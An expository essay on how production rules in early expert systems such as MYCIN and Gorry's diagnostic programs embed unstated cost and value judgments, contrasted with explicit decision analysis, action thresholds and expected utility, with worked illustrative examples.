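# Hidden assumptions about costs and values in rule-based expert systems

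## What a machine must assume before it can choose an action

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or acts in a narrow field, such as treating infections or repairing aircraft engines, by applying knowledge supplied by human specialists. Many expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s store that knowledge as production rules, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this". Many of these rules end in an action, and an action that helps in one case can do harm in another. A doctor who gives a drug before the diagnosis is certain will treat some people who did not need it, while one who waits will leave some sick people untreated for longer. A rule for when to give the drug therefore implies a value judgment about how bad each error is compared with the other, whether or not the rule's writer stated that judgment.

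Decision analysis, a discipline that emerged in the 1960s, approaches the same choices by stating the options, probabilities and values separately and then combining them. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) compares this approach with rule-based systems and observes that decision analysts build an explicit model of preferences, which is "only implicit or absent" in rules. The difference between implicit and absent matters because people can uncover preferences and question whether they are right only if the rules contain them.

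### How a program of rules arrives at an action

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey first published in 1977, describe three parts that such programs share: a set of rules, a data base of facts about the case at hand, and an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts. The interpreter runs in a loop. It compares the conditions of the rules with the data base, picks one rule whose conditions match, carries out that rule's action, and starts again with the data base as it now stands. (Some programs attach a number to each fact for how well the evidence supports it, as the medical program MYCIN did with its certainty factors.)

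Suppose a small clinic program holds three rules:

1. If the temperature is 38.0 °C or higher, record that the patient has a fever.
2. If the patient has a fever, give the drug.
3. If the patient has a fever and is stable, order a blood test and wait for the result.

A nurse enters a temperature of 39.1 °C and marks the patient as stable. On the first pass, only rule 1 matches, and the interpreter adds "fever" to the data base. On the second pass, rules 2 and 3 both match, but their recommendations are incompatible. Conflict resolution is the procedure by which a program picks one of several matching rules. In the simplest design, the interpreter goes through the rules in a fixed order and takes the first that matches, so this patient gets the drug. Another common procedure prefers the rule with more conditions, on the grounds that it covers a special case, and the same patient then waits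 for a test. UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution* describes a third procedure, used in OPS5, a programming language for rule-based systems, in which no rule fires twice on the same data and rules that match the newest data go first.

These procedures make good engineering sense because they stop a program from looping and keep its search on one line of reasoning. None of them refers to what happens to the patient, yet in the clinic program the procedure determines whether a patient with a temperature of 39.1 °C gets a drug. Some designers later let stated preferences guide this step.

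Rule 1 concludes a fact, whereas rules 2 and 3 select an action. The interpreter handles all three the same way, by matching a condition and performing an operation. Given a definition of fever, a thermometer can show whether rule 1 gave the right result, but no instrument can show that giving the drug was the right policy, because that depends on how bad the untreated disease is compared with the side effects. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) gives an example from aviation that shows the same difference. After a report of smoke from an aircraft engine, the airline can replace the engine at once, which is expensive but will probably keep the flight on schedule, or try to repair it on the aircraft, which is cheaper but may fail and cause a delay. The rule "If there is heavy smoke, replace the engine" therefore includes a judgment about how much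 avoiding a delay is worth, whereas "Heavy smoke points to a bearing fault" is only a claim about engines.

Someone editing one sort of rule can easily change the effect of the other without noticing. If everyone with a recorded fever gets the drug, the 38.0 threshold in rule 1 determines who gets it. A specialist who raised the threshold to 38.5 would be changing treatment policy while appearing to edit a definition.

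### Probability, utility and risk attitude

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. Henrion and colleagues use the word in its subjective sense, for one person's degree of belief given what that person knows, which allows a specialist to state a probability even where nobody has kept statistics. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person or body whose decision it is. Wellman and colleagues list what a complete decision model has to contain: the available acts, their possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each act, and an order of preference. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

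EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

Utility need not rise in proportion to money or years of life. Henrion and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Both offers are worth $500 on average, so the preference for the sure sum shows an aversion to risk. If utility is the square root of the sum, for example, the sure $500 has a utility of about 22.4 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 15.8, the same as $250 for certain. A person's risk attitude is how strongly they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average, and a medical rule can assume one too. A rule that picks the operation with the longest average survival suits a patient who is indifferent between five more years for certain and an even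 chance of ten years or none. A patient who wants to see a child finish school in four years would probably prefer the certain five years.

### The action threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied expected utility to a simple medical choice. A patient may have a treatable disease, no further test is available, and the doctor must decide whether to treat. Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility. The figures below are invented for illustration, on a scale where 1 is full health.

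| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Do not treat | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The derivation, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate, needs two differences from this table. The benefit B is what treatment gains for a sick person, 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. It is a net figure, because a sick patient suffers the side effects too. The harm C is what treatment costs a well person, 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, then treating instead of not treating changes expected utility by

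p × B − (1 − p) × C

Treatment is the better choice when this quantity is above zero, that is, when the odds of disease, p/(1 − p), exceed C/B. Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p* = C / (B + C)

With B = 0.20 and C = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. We can check this using the utilities in the table. At p = 0.30, treating has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.905, against 0.880 for not treating. At p = 0.10, the figures are 0.935 and 0.960, so the doctor should not treat.

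The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so it stays at 0.20 if both double. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states the general result that an analysis starting from four utilities is equivalent to one starting from a single threshold. A designer can therefore write "treat above 20%" without assigning any utilities. Measures such as net benefit, which researchers now use to judge hospital prediction models, build on this equivalence. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as a link between degrees of evidence and a yes-or-no decision to act.

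When a test is available, there are two thresholds instead of one. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived a "testing" threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile between the two. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test as well as the benefits and risks of the treatment. So rule 3 of the clinic program, which orders a blood test and looks merely cautious, also depends on a weighing of risks and benefits.

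The formula also has a condition of use. It assumes that probabilities and utilities are independent, so that the badness of an outcome stays the same whatever the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when doctors define the disease by the very event that treatment should prevent. A patient who has had one blood clot in a deep vein may have another, and the "disease" in question is that second clot. If the analyst counts the clot once in the probability and again in the utility, the result is wrong. Their remedy is to treat the underlying condition as certain and to calculate a threshold for the risk of the event itself:

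threshold risk = RV × H / RRR

H is the harm the treatment causes, RRR is the proportion of events it prevents, and RV is how much the patient minds the harm relative to the event. Suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots. A patient who minds a bleed and a clot equally should take the drug if the risk of a new clot is above 2.5%. A patient who minds a bleed three times as much as a clot should take it only if the risk is above 7.5%. The medical facts are the same for both patients, but a program with one fixed cut-off will give one of them the wrong advice whenever the risk is between 2.5% and 7.5%.

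Published cut-offs seldom come with such a calculation. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that many guidelines class a five-year risk of a new clot above 30% as high and a risk of 3% or less as low, and that it is unclear how these thresholds were chosen. A knowledge engineer (the person who turns a specialist's knowledge into rules) who copied the 30% figure into a program would also be copying an unknown person's judgment about how to weigh clots against bleeding.

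### Running the derivation backwards

The formula takes values and gives a threshold. An analyst who already has a rule can use it the other way round. If a rule recommends treatment for a group of patients in which a proportion p has the disease, the advice maximizes expected utility only if

C/B ≤ p / (1 − p)

In a clinic where 30% of feverish patients have the disease, the rule "if fever, treat" is justified only if C/B, the harm of treating a well person divided by the benefit of treating a sick one, is at most 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The benefit must then be at least 2.3 times the harm. In a clinic where only 10% of feverish patients have the disease, the bound drops to 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the benefit must be at least nine times the harm. The same rule therefore depends on a much stronger assumption about the drug in the second clinic.

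The aircraft engine example works the same way. In Wellman and colleagues' illustrative figures for the DC-10, the probability of a heavy smoke report is 75% when an engine has a bearing fault and 1% when it has none. Suppose this is the only fault that matters. If one engine in a hundred in a fleet has it, Bayes's theorem (the formula for revising a probability given evidence) gives a 43% probability of a fault after a heavy smoke report. In a second fleet, where only one engine in a thousand has it, the probability is 7%. The rule "If there is heavy smoke, replace the engine" is then right for the first fleet as long as a needless replacement costs the airline no more than about three quarters of what a needed one saves. For the second fleet, the limit is about one thirteenth.

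This procedure gives a bound on C/B, often a loose one. The fever rule in the first clinic is compatible with any C/B up to 0.43. The patients whom the program does not treat provide a lower bound. If 2% of patients without fever have the disease, withholding the drug from them makes sense only if C/B is at least 0.02. The whole policy therefore places the ratio between 0.02 and 0.43. A specialist could accept it whether they thought the good of treating a sick person was three times the harm of treating a well one or forty times. A finer rule would narrow the range. If the program scored patients by risk, treating those at 22% and sending home those at 18%, the ratio would have to lie between 0.22 and 0.28.

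The other difficulty is that a rule confounds probability with value. Suppose two specialists both endorse "if fever, treat". The first believes that 30% of feverish patients have the disease and puts C/B at 0.40, which gives an action threshold of 29%. The second believes that 10% have it and puts C/B at 0.10, for a threshold of 9%. They disagree about both the disease and the drug, yet they write the same rule. If a survey then finds that the true figure is 20%, the first specialist ought to withdraw the rule and the second ought to keep it. We can't decide between them from the rule alone, because it shows only that its writer put the probability above the threshold, and gives neither number. To recover the values, we would need to get the probabilities from another source.

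Researchers have applied the same reasoning to people. According to *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (1986), an analyst can use clinicians' decisions to derive the probabilities at which they begin to test or treat, and differences in these thresholds may help to explain why some clinicians order more tests than others. Inferring a clinician's values from a threshold assumes that the clinician was maximizing expected utility. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that people often do not, and other researchers have based threshold models on regret instead. A doctor who treats at a 5% probability of disease may think the drug is nearly harmless, or may remember a patient who died because of an earlier delay.

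### Where an implied value judgment can sit

The weighing of outcomes can be in several places in a rule-based program, and only some of them are visible to a person who reads the rules one at a time. *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987) gives an example with enough options to show most of them. A computer operator sees that the print queue is almost full. A huge file is waiting for a printer that is out of service, and if the queue fills up, the whole system will crash. The operator can delete the file, which loses the owner's goodwill; print it on a fast printer, which uses expensive paper; copy it to tape and print it later, which takes the operator's labour; or send it back to its owner's storage, which takes the owner's time. In a program that takes over the operator's job, the weighing of these drawbacks can be in any of the following places.

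- A condition. "If the file belongs to a student, delete it" ranks people. In medicine, "if the patient is under 70, operate" may reflect the dangers of surgery for the old or a view that their remaining years count for less, and the wording is the same either way.
- A cut-off, such as the level at which the program treats the queue as nearly full. A low figure buys safety from a crash at the price of more interruptions for users.
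- A priority order among rules. If the tape rule stands above the paper rule, the operator's labour is cheap and paper is dear. Klein remarks that with a fixed order the justification stays outside the program, in the programmer's mind.
- An excluded option. If the programmer never wrote a rule for deletion, the program will let the system crash before it destroys a user's work. No rule expresses this policy, so a reader who checks every rule will not come across it.
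- A default, which is whatever happens when no rule matches. In a treatment program the default is usually to recommend nothing, and for a sick patient that amounts to a decision not to treat.

Klein also sorts programs by whether they order their choices in a fixed way, by a built-in algorithm, arbitrarily, or by an explicit model that represents the objectives and combines them according to some theory. Only an explicit model lets a user inspect and change how the objectives are weighed. Klein considers an implicit method sufficient when choosing is not an important part of the task, because nobody will need to explain or revise the choice. For example, a program that searches for a proof can try its rules in any convenient order, because the order affects only computing time.

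### Whether a machine "must" encode values

The claim that any machine acting under uncertainty must have values encoded in it is too strong as it stands.

One exception is dominance, where one option is at least as good as every other whatever the true state of the world, and better in at least one state. If two drugs cure the same infections equally well and one has fewer side effects, a program can recommend the milder one without any view on how side effects compare with the disease. In the formula, a treatment that does no harm to healthy people has C = 0, so there is no harm to weigh against the benefit. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* requires C to be above zero because, it says, every treatment does some harm in reality. If that is right, treating will rarely dominate not treating, although one treatment may well dominate another. Dominance removes the need for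 a ratio between goods and harms, but somebody still has to rank the outcomes and decide which effects count. The milder drug may be more expensive, for example, in which case it dominates only if price is not counted.

Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, described another exception in 1955. He argued that people and organizations seldom compare all their options, but look at them one by one and take the first that is good enough. He later called this satisficing. A satisficing program for the print queue might accept any action that frees enough space, costs less than $50 and delays no user by more than a day. The program contains no exchange rate between dollars and hours, so any rate an analyst inferred from it would be the analyst's own addition. It still contains values, in the levels that count as good enough and in the order of search. If paper costs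 $40 and the tape would delay the owner by six hours, both actions are acceptable, and the program chooses whichever it checks first. Reversing the order would reverse the choice, even if nobody's wants had changed. No utility function over the outcomes alone can explain a strict preference for paper in one run and for tape in the next.

The word "must" also needs care because a single rule can prove little. If the probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and B and C can take any positive values, each choice is best under some ratio C/B. A coin toss that came up "treat" would meet that condition as easily as a specialist's considered rule. So the statement that "if fever, treat" presupposes a C/B of at most 0.43 describes when the advice is good. It does not show that the author ever held a view on the ratio or that the program encoded one.

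A set of rules is more informative than a single rule, because one ratio has to fit them all, and sometimes none does. Wellman and colleagues state that a utility function exists for a decision maker whose preferences and probabilities obey the axioms of decision theory. One axiom rules out circular preferences, and a rule base that several specialists wrote over several years can easily break it. In the print queue, one rule might rank tape above paper, a second paper above deletion, and a third deletion above tape, all in otherwise identical circumstances. No utilities for the three outcomes are consistent with all three rules.

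The same failure can occur with numbers. Suppose the clinic program treats feverish patients, of whom 10% have the disease, and withholds the same drug from coughing patients without fever, of whom 30% have it. The first rule requires a C/B of at most 0.11 and the second a C/B of at least 0.43. An analyst should check two possible explanations before calling the program incoherent. The coughing patients may be older and tolerate the drug badly, in which case C is higher for them and the rules are consistent. Or the specialist who wrote the second rule may have mistakenly believed that the disease was rare among people with a cough. If neither explanation holds, no single weighing of benefit against harm is consistent with both rules. The program will still recommend the drug for feverish patients and withhold it from coughing patients, who are three times as likely to have the disease.

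## Medical programs that stated costs and values, 1959 to 1978

The first researchers to propose computers for medical decisions treated weighing outcomes as a separate step. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) divided a physician's reasoning into symbolic logic, probability and value theory. Logic rules out every combination of diseases that could not produce the patient's symptoms, and probability ranks the rest. The physician then uses value theory to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

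Suppose that logic has narrowed a patient's diagnosis to two diseases, A with a probability of 60% and B with 40% (the figures are invented). Treatment X cures 90% of patients with A and 20% of those with B, while treatment Y cures 60% of either group. If only cures count, X is slightly better, at 62% against 60%. Now suppose that uncured patients with A spend a few more weeks in bed and uncured patients with B die. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for a cure, a physician might put the longer illness at 0.8. X then averages 0.67 and Y averages 0.79, so Y is clearly better, with the same probabilities. Because the probabilities and values are stated separately, a colleague who disagrees can say whether the mistake is in the 40% or in the 0.8.

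In a companion paper, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted suggested that computers could help evaluate alternative courses of action, but they warned that much work remained in testing the methods under practical conditions. One obstacle was that computers then ran jobs in batches. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a later commentary, notes that this made it impractical to build a program that could advise a doctor step by step.

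### Weighing a test against a wrong diagnosis

Time-sharing computers, which let a user type a question and get a reply during the same session, removed that obstacle in the 1960s. Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, describe a program that balances the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of further testing. The computer scientist Anthony Gorry had already explained the calculations for a program with the same main parts. Gorry (1967), in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, requires the user to supply:

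1. the possible diseases, with the probability of each before any findings;
2. the probability of each symptom or test result in each disease;
3. the cost of each test;
4. for every pair of diseases, the loss from diagnosing one when the patient has the other.

Gorry counts money, skilled staff's time, discomfort and danger to the patient as costs of a test, and the user must express all of these in the same units as the losses from a wrong diagnosis.

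A session begins when the doctor types in a complaint, such as a persistent cough. The program uses Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability of each disease, then works out the average loss from each diagnosis it could give immediately. For each test, it adds the cost of the test to the average loss that would remain after the result. It recommends whichever option has the lowest total. If that is a test, the doctor carries it out and enters the result, and the cycle repeats until no test is worth its cost.

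In an invented example of the arithmetic, a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia and a 70% chance of bronchitis, and the losses are as follows.

| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient has bronchitis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose pneumonia | 0 | 20 |
| Diagnose bronchitis | 100 | 0 |

Diagnosing bronchitis at once has an average loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and diagnosing pneumonia at once has an average loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14. An X-ray costs 3 and shows a shadow in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those with bronchitis. If the doctor diagnoses pneumonia when there is a shadow and bronchitis when there is none, the average loss from errors is 0.07 × 20 + 0.03 × 100 = 4.4. Adding the cost of the X-ray brings the total to 7.4, which is less than 14, so the program requests the X-ray. It would do so at any cost below 9.6.

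If the X-ray were unavailable, the program would diagnose pneumonia even though the patient more probably has bronchitis, because its diagnosis is a decision about which error to risk. If the drug were nearly harmless, so that the loss from wrongly diagnosing pneumonia was 2 instead of 20, the average loss from diagnosing pneumonia at once would be 1.4, and the program would skip the X-ray. A doctor who objects can look at the probabilities and the table of losses separately and change either.

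Many diagnostic programs of the period had no such table and ranked diseases by probability. In *Decision Theory in Medicine*, a critical review of the field, Albert (1978) infers that these programs give every diagnosis the same utility, which he calls "neither necessary nor realistic". Some diseases matter a great deal to the patient, while others matter little and do not respond to treatment. The most probable diagnosis is always the best one only if all errors in Gorry's table have the same cost.

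Gorry also used the losses to decide which problem to investigate first. When a patient's symptoms point to separate problems, such as a severe cough and a sore ankle, the program sorts the symptoms into groups. It gives each disease a seriousness score derived from the loss table, then averages the scores in each group, weighted by probability. The program investigates the group with the highest average first, so it may set aside several signs of a common cold to pursue a single sign of cancer.

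But the program could not look far ahead. Gorry calculated that even with one specific test for each of ten diseases, there would be about 30,000 ways to run five of them in sequence (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240). He therefore let the user limit how many tests ahead the program searched, and set a probability below which it ignored a disease when choosing tests. In his example, diseases A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the cut-off is 0.45, so the program considers only tests that are relevant to C. If A is a curable cancer and the only test for it has no bearing on C, the program will not consider that test, however large the loss for missing A. A shortcut meant to save computing time can thus override values that the user has stated. Gorry acknowledged that such limits could lead to worse testing strategies.

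### The kidney failure program

In 1973 Gorry, Jerome Kassirer and colleagues applied decision analysis to acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function. Its causes need different and sometimes opposite treatments. Fluids help a patient who is dehydrated but can overload one whose kidneys no longer produce urine. Surgery can relieve a blockage but exposes a patient without one to needless danger. Some of the tests that would tell these cases apart are also risky. The program first gathered the information it could get at little risk, then compared the riskier tests and the treatments by expected utility.

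Specialists supplied the probabilities. According to Albert, physicians who supplied the probabilities for analyses of this period usually supplied the utilities too. He cites the kidney program as an example of assigning utilities when questioning each patient was not feasible. He also finds it hard to imagine a simple way to put a patient's own values into an automated program. The explicit values in the kidney program were therefore not the patient's. Like Gorry's earlier program, the kidney program stopped pursuing diagnoses beyond a cut-off probability.

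Albert cites the kidney program among analyses that "seem to perform well" when researchers compare them with expert judgment or trial results. Agreement with specialists is limited evidence here, because specialists had provided the program's numbers. It suggests that the calculation can combine their separate judgments into advice they would accept, but it cannot show that the advice was good for patients. If specialists set a utility too low and those who judged the advice shared that valuation, the comparison would not reveal the error. Albert found very little data on whether decision analysis led to better outcomes. In one study he describes, by Dennis Fryback in 1974, decision analysis clearly improved decisions as measured by utilities stated beforehand, but the study did not show that patients fared better.

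### Why many researchers turned to rules

Many researchers in artificial intelligence had lost interest in decision theory by the late 1970s. Henrion and colleagues say this was partly because researchers saw the theory as hopelessly intractable and unable to express the rich structure of human knowledge. They cite two works for this view, one of which is a 1973 article by Gorry himself.

One difficulty was the number of probabilities needed. If a patient can have any combination of 20 diseases, and each of 30 findings is either present or absent, there are about a million combinations of diseases and a billion combinations of findings, so a complete table needs about a million billion probabilities. If every patient has exactly one disease, and the findings are independent of one another once the disease is known, 600 probabilities linking findings to diseases are enough, plus one for the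 frequency of each disease. Albert also gives 600 as the number of calculations per patient, and reports that larger problems could become unwieldy "for even a modern computer".

Treating findings as independent made the table manageable, but it could also distort the results. Suppose a disease has a probability of 10%, and a finding is five times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The finding raises the probability to 36%. If a second finding repeats the information in the first, the probability should stay at 36%, but a program that treats the two as independent raises it to 74%. If the program's utilities set the threshold for treatment at 50%, it would then recommend treatment even though the correct probability is below the threshold. Gorry's program let users specify how findings depended on each other, but they had to do so separately for each disease.

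The other complaint was that probabilities left out much of what physicians know. A specialist can explain that a blocked ureter raises pressure in the kidney, which damages its tissue and so reduces its ability to clear waste. A list of how often each finding occurs in each disease does not record this chain of causes. Albert mentions a related problem, that symptoms change over the course of a disease.

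Decision analysts replied that specialists could supply subjective probabilities where data were short. Henrion and colleagues describe decision analysis as replacing one hard judgment, about which action is best, with several easier subjective judgments about probabilities and preferences. This is a good answer to the shortage of data, but it helps less when a specialist must answer several hundred questions or a computer must search thousands of test sequences.

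Even some critics wanted to keep part of the method. In 1978 Peter Szolovits and Stephen Pauker compared several medical programs and concluded that expert performance would require both categorical rules and probabilities. They wanted rules to narrow a case to a few possibilities, and probabilities to compare them and eventually recommend treatment. Such a program would still explicitly weigh benefits against harms when it chose a treatment.

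A table of losses helps in choosing an action only if there are probabilities to multiply the losses by. Researchers who gave up the probabilities because they were too numerous or too crude therefore had no obvious use for the losses either, although none of these difficulties was a reason to leave values unstated.

### Albert's critique of utilities

Albert, a physician, thought that researchers had satisfactorily resolved most of the problems with probability estimates, but that "the utility problems still plague most analyses".

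Albert's criticism begins with how analysts measure utility. In the standard procedure, a person chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble between a better and a worse one, and the analyst varies the odds until the person has no preference. Suppose a patient finds a permanent limp exactly as acceptable as an operation with a 95% chance of full health and a 5% chance of death. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the limp has a utility of 0.95. The procedure assumes that such odds exist for any three outcomes a person can rank. Albert doubted that people can compare life, death and pain with money or time off work in this way, and asked whether their choices between gambles always reflect what they want. He partly answered this doubt himself by noting that people accept some risk of death whenever they climb a mountain or drive a car.

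Albert also objected that utilities differ from person to person. A surgical scar or a week of pain matters more to one patient than to another, so an analyst cannot properly apply one person's figures to someone else. Strictly, the analyst would have to repeat the gambles for every patient and every decision. Using the physician's values avoids that work, but Albert thought neither the physician's values nor the patient's were adequate on their own. He thought good clinicians had a skill for combining the two, but he knew of no formula for it.

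Kassirer had replied to such criticisms in 1976. According to Albert, Kassirer accepted that some were correct but argued that they missed the point, because utilities will often be the same across people and over time. In his view, the analysis is not rigorous but is considerably better than informal clinical reasoning.

This reply works better in some cases than in others. For the two patients considering a blood thinner, whose thresholds were 2.5% and 7.5%, the difference in values changes the decision if the risk of a new clot is 5% but not if it is 20%. Sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumed numbers to see when the advice changes, can distinguish these situations if the program has explicit utilities. Albert points out that analysts usually varied probabilities and utilities separately and rarely considered that both might be wrong at once.

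Some analysts did not put outcomes on a common scale. In a 1971 study that Albert describes, Bunch and Andrew listed the expected days in hospital, days off work, amputations and deaths for each treatment, and left readers to choose according to their own values. Albert thought this was possible only when there were few options and relatively few tangible effects.

Albert also discussed flow charts, which guide a physician through a series of questions much as a chain of if-then rules does. A chart for chest pain might include the question of whether the pain gets worse when the patient breathes in, with a different next question for each answer. Such charts generally don't specify probabilities or utilities. For a suspected blood clot in the lung, a chart might list a scan as the next step, while a decision analysis might compare the scan with starting treatment at once. He concluded that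 flow charts codify accepted medical practice, whereas decision analyses investigate or evaluate it.

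## MYCIN: value judgments inside certainty factors and drug rankings, 1972 to 1984

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, had to make the same kind of choice without a table of losses like Gorry's. Edward Shortliffe, then a student of medicine and computer science, developed it at Stanford University in the 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. It first covered blood infections and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat both before a laboratory can identify the organism. A narrow prescription may not work against that organism, but every extra drug has its own side effects.

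A MYCIN consultation had two stages. The program first questioned the doctor and applied its rules (200 in 1975, almost 500 by 1978) to list the organisms to treat, then chose drugs to cover them. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reproduces a sample printout for a patient with two organisms. One may be either of two kinds of streptococcus, and the other is Pseudomonas, a bacterium that resists most common antibiotics. MYCIN recommends penicillin and gentamicin together, with the dose of each. The printout does not include a reason for preferring these two drugs to others, but the program had weighed good and bad outcomes at several points before recommending them.

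### How certainty factors combine

One rule from the 1975 version covers an unidentified organism that is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow in air. It concludes, with "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)", that the organism belongs to a family of gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports or opposes the conclusion. Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a finding raises the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 55%, it removes 45 of the 90 percentage points of doubt, so its certainty factor is 0.5. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), this became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

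When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them as

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

With X = 0.4 and Y = 0.5, the result is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A third rule at 0.3 raises it to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. The total approaches 1 but cannot pass it, and the order of the rules does not affect it.

Many of MYCIN's rules treat a condition as unknown unless its certainty factor is above 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's 1984 book, explains that the team added this cut-off to stop the program from pursuing weak leads and asking needless questions. The chapter describes the cut-off as a practical device, not part of the theory, but it could still affect treatment. Two pieces of evidence at 0.1 each combine to 0.19, so these rules treat the condition as unknown, while a third piece at 0.1 raises the total to 0.27, which is above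 the cut-off.

Until about 1977, MYCIN combined the evidence for an organism and the evidence against it separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine rules in favour might bring the support to 0.999, and a single rule against, at 0.8, would reduce the result to 0.199, just below the cut-off. The team noticed that this sometimes led to wrong conclusions, and team member Bill van Melle changed the formula. When two certainty factors have opposite signs, the new version divides their sum by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. The same evidence now gives 0.199/0.2, or more than 0.99. Nobody had intended the old formula as a medical policy of easily dismissing dangerous organisms, but in effect it was one.

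The last step in drawing up the list also affected which organisms would be treated. MYCIN sorted the possible organisms by certainty factor and cut the list at the largest gap. Suppose four organisms score 0.80, 0.75, 0.35 and 0.21 (invented figures). The largest gap comes after the second, so the program drops the other two. If the first two had scored 0.50 and 0.42, the largest gap would come after the third, and the organism at 0.35 would stay on the list. Under this procedure, the case for treating an organism depends partly on how the others score, whereas in an expected-utility calculation it depends on the organism's own probability and the consequences of missing it.

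### Danger counted as certainty

Some of MYCIN's certainty factors came from published statistics, such as those linking the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, but most did not. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes the factors as a mixture of probability and cost-benefit reasoning, and reports the criticism that utilities are "buried" in the numbers. In its example, several organisms can infect a patient's burns, but the rule points to Pseudomonas and leaves out several of the others. Pseudomonas infections are often fatal and most common antibiotics do not work against them, so the rule writers gave the organism extra weight to make sure the program considered it when choosing treatment.

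William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, came to the same conclusion when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His analysis, first published in 1983, covers rules that rest on a causal argument, for example that steroids weaken a patient's defences and so allow certain bacteria to cause meningitis. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that in such rules the certainty factor generally captures both how strongly the evidence points to a diagnosis and how important it is to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment.

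MYCIN also had rules that raised the score of an organism that was already suspected. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the 1984 book, gives the high risk of failing to treat as one reason for writing them. If Pseudomonas had a score of 0.25 and such a rule contributed 0.4, the new score would be 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.55. Some of these rules also required a further finding, such as a characteristic skin lesion, which is real evidence. But to the extent that the increase reflected the danger of Pseudomonas, the program was reporting more certainty that the organism was present when nothing new had been learned about the patient.

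This made the rules hard to correct. Suppose a specialist thinks the evidence from a burn justifies 0.3 for Pseudomonas but writes 0.6 because missing it can be fatal. Doctors at another hospital find that Pseudomonas is half as common among their own burn patients. They should reduce only the part of the number that reflects frequency, but they can't tell from the 0.6 how large that part is. They might also misread the program's output. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, lists among the program's capabilities naming each possible organism with an estimate of its likelihood. If the rule writers had raised the numbers for an organism because it was deadly, that estimate would be too high.

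The team came close to separating an organism's probability from its danger. In 1976 the physician Victor Yu was writing rules for meningitis, many with certainty factors as low as 0.05. He expected these to add up, and five rules at 0.05 were enough to pass the 0.2 cut-off. To find a scale that worked, he had adjusted the numbers of various rules to suit the cut-off and the combining formula. Shortliffe suggested keeping one record of which organism was present, called IDENT, and another of which organisms the treatment should cover, called COVERFOR. Buchanan wanted this done as soon as possible because it would help clarify the basis for MYCIN's recommendations. With two records, a specialist could mark an organism as unlikely but worth treating. COVERFOR would still combine danger and probability in a single number, but IDENT could record belief alone.

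In the same exchange of messages, Jan Aikins, another member of the team, worried that experts on the East Coast would disagree with Stanford's certainty factors, and that defining the numbers rigorously would invite such disagreement. Yu replied that this was an advantage, since anyone with data against a rule should be heard. His answer works for disagreements about how often an organism occurs, but a doctor in Boston might accept all of Stanford's data and still want a lower number because she feared the drug's side effects more. The certainty factor would give her no way to express that objection separately.

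In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every certainty factor rounded to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the drugs in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests that the prescriptions were stable because a single drug often covers many organisms. The experiment shows that MYCIN did not depend on fine distinctions between numbers. But rounding moves some numbers up and others down, so the experiment did not test what would happen if the rule writers had feared one organism less and given it lower numbers throughout.

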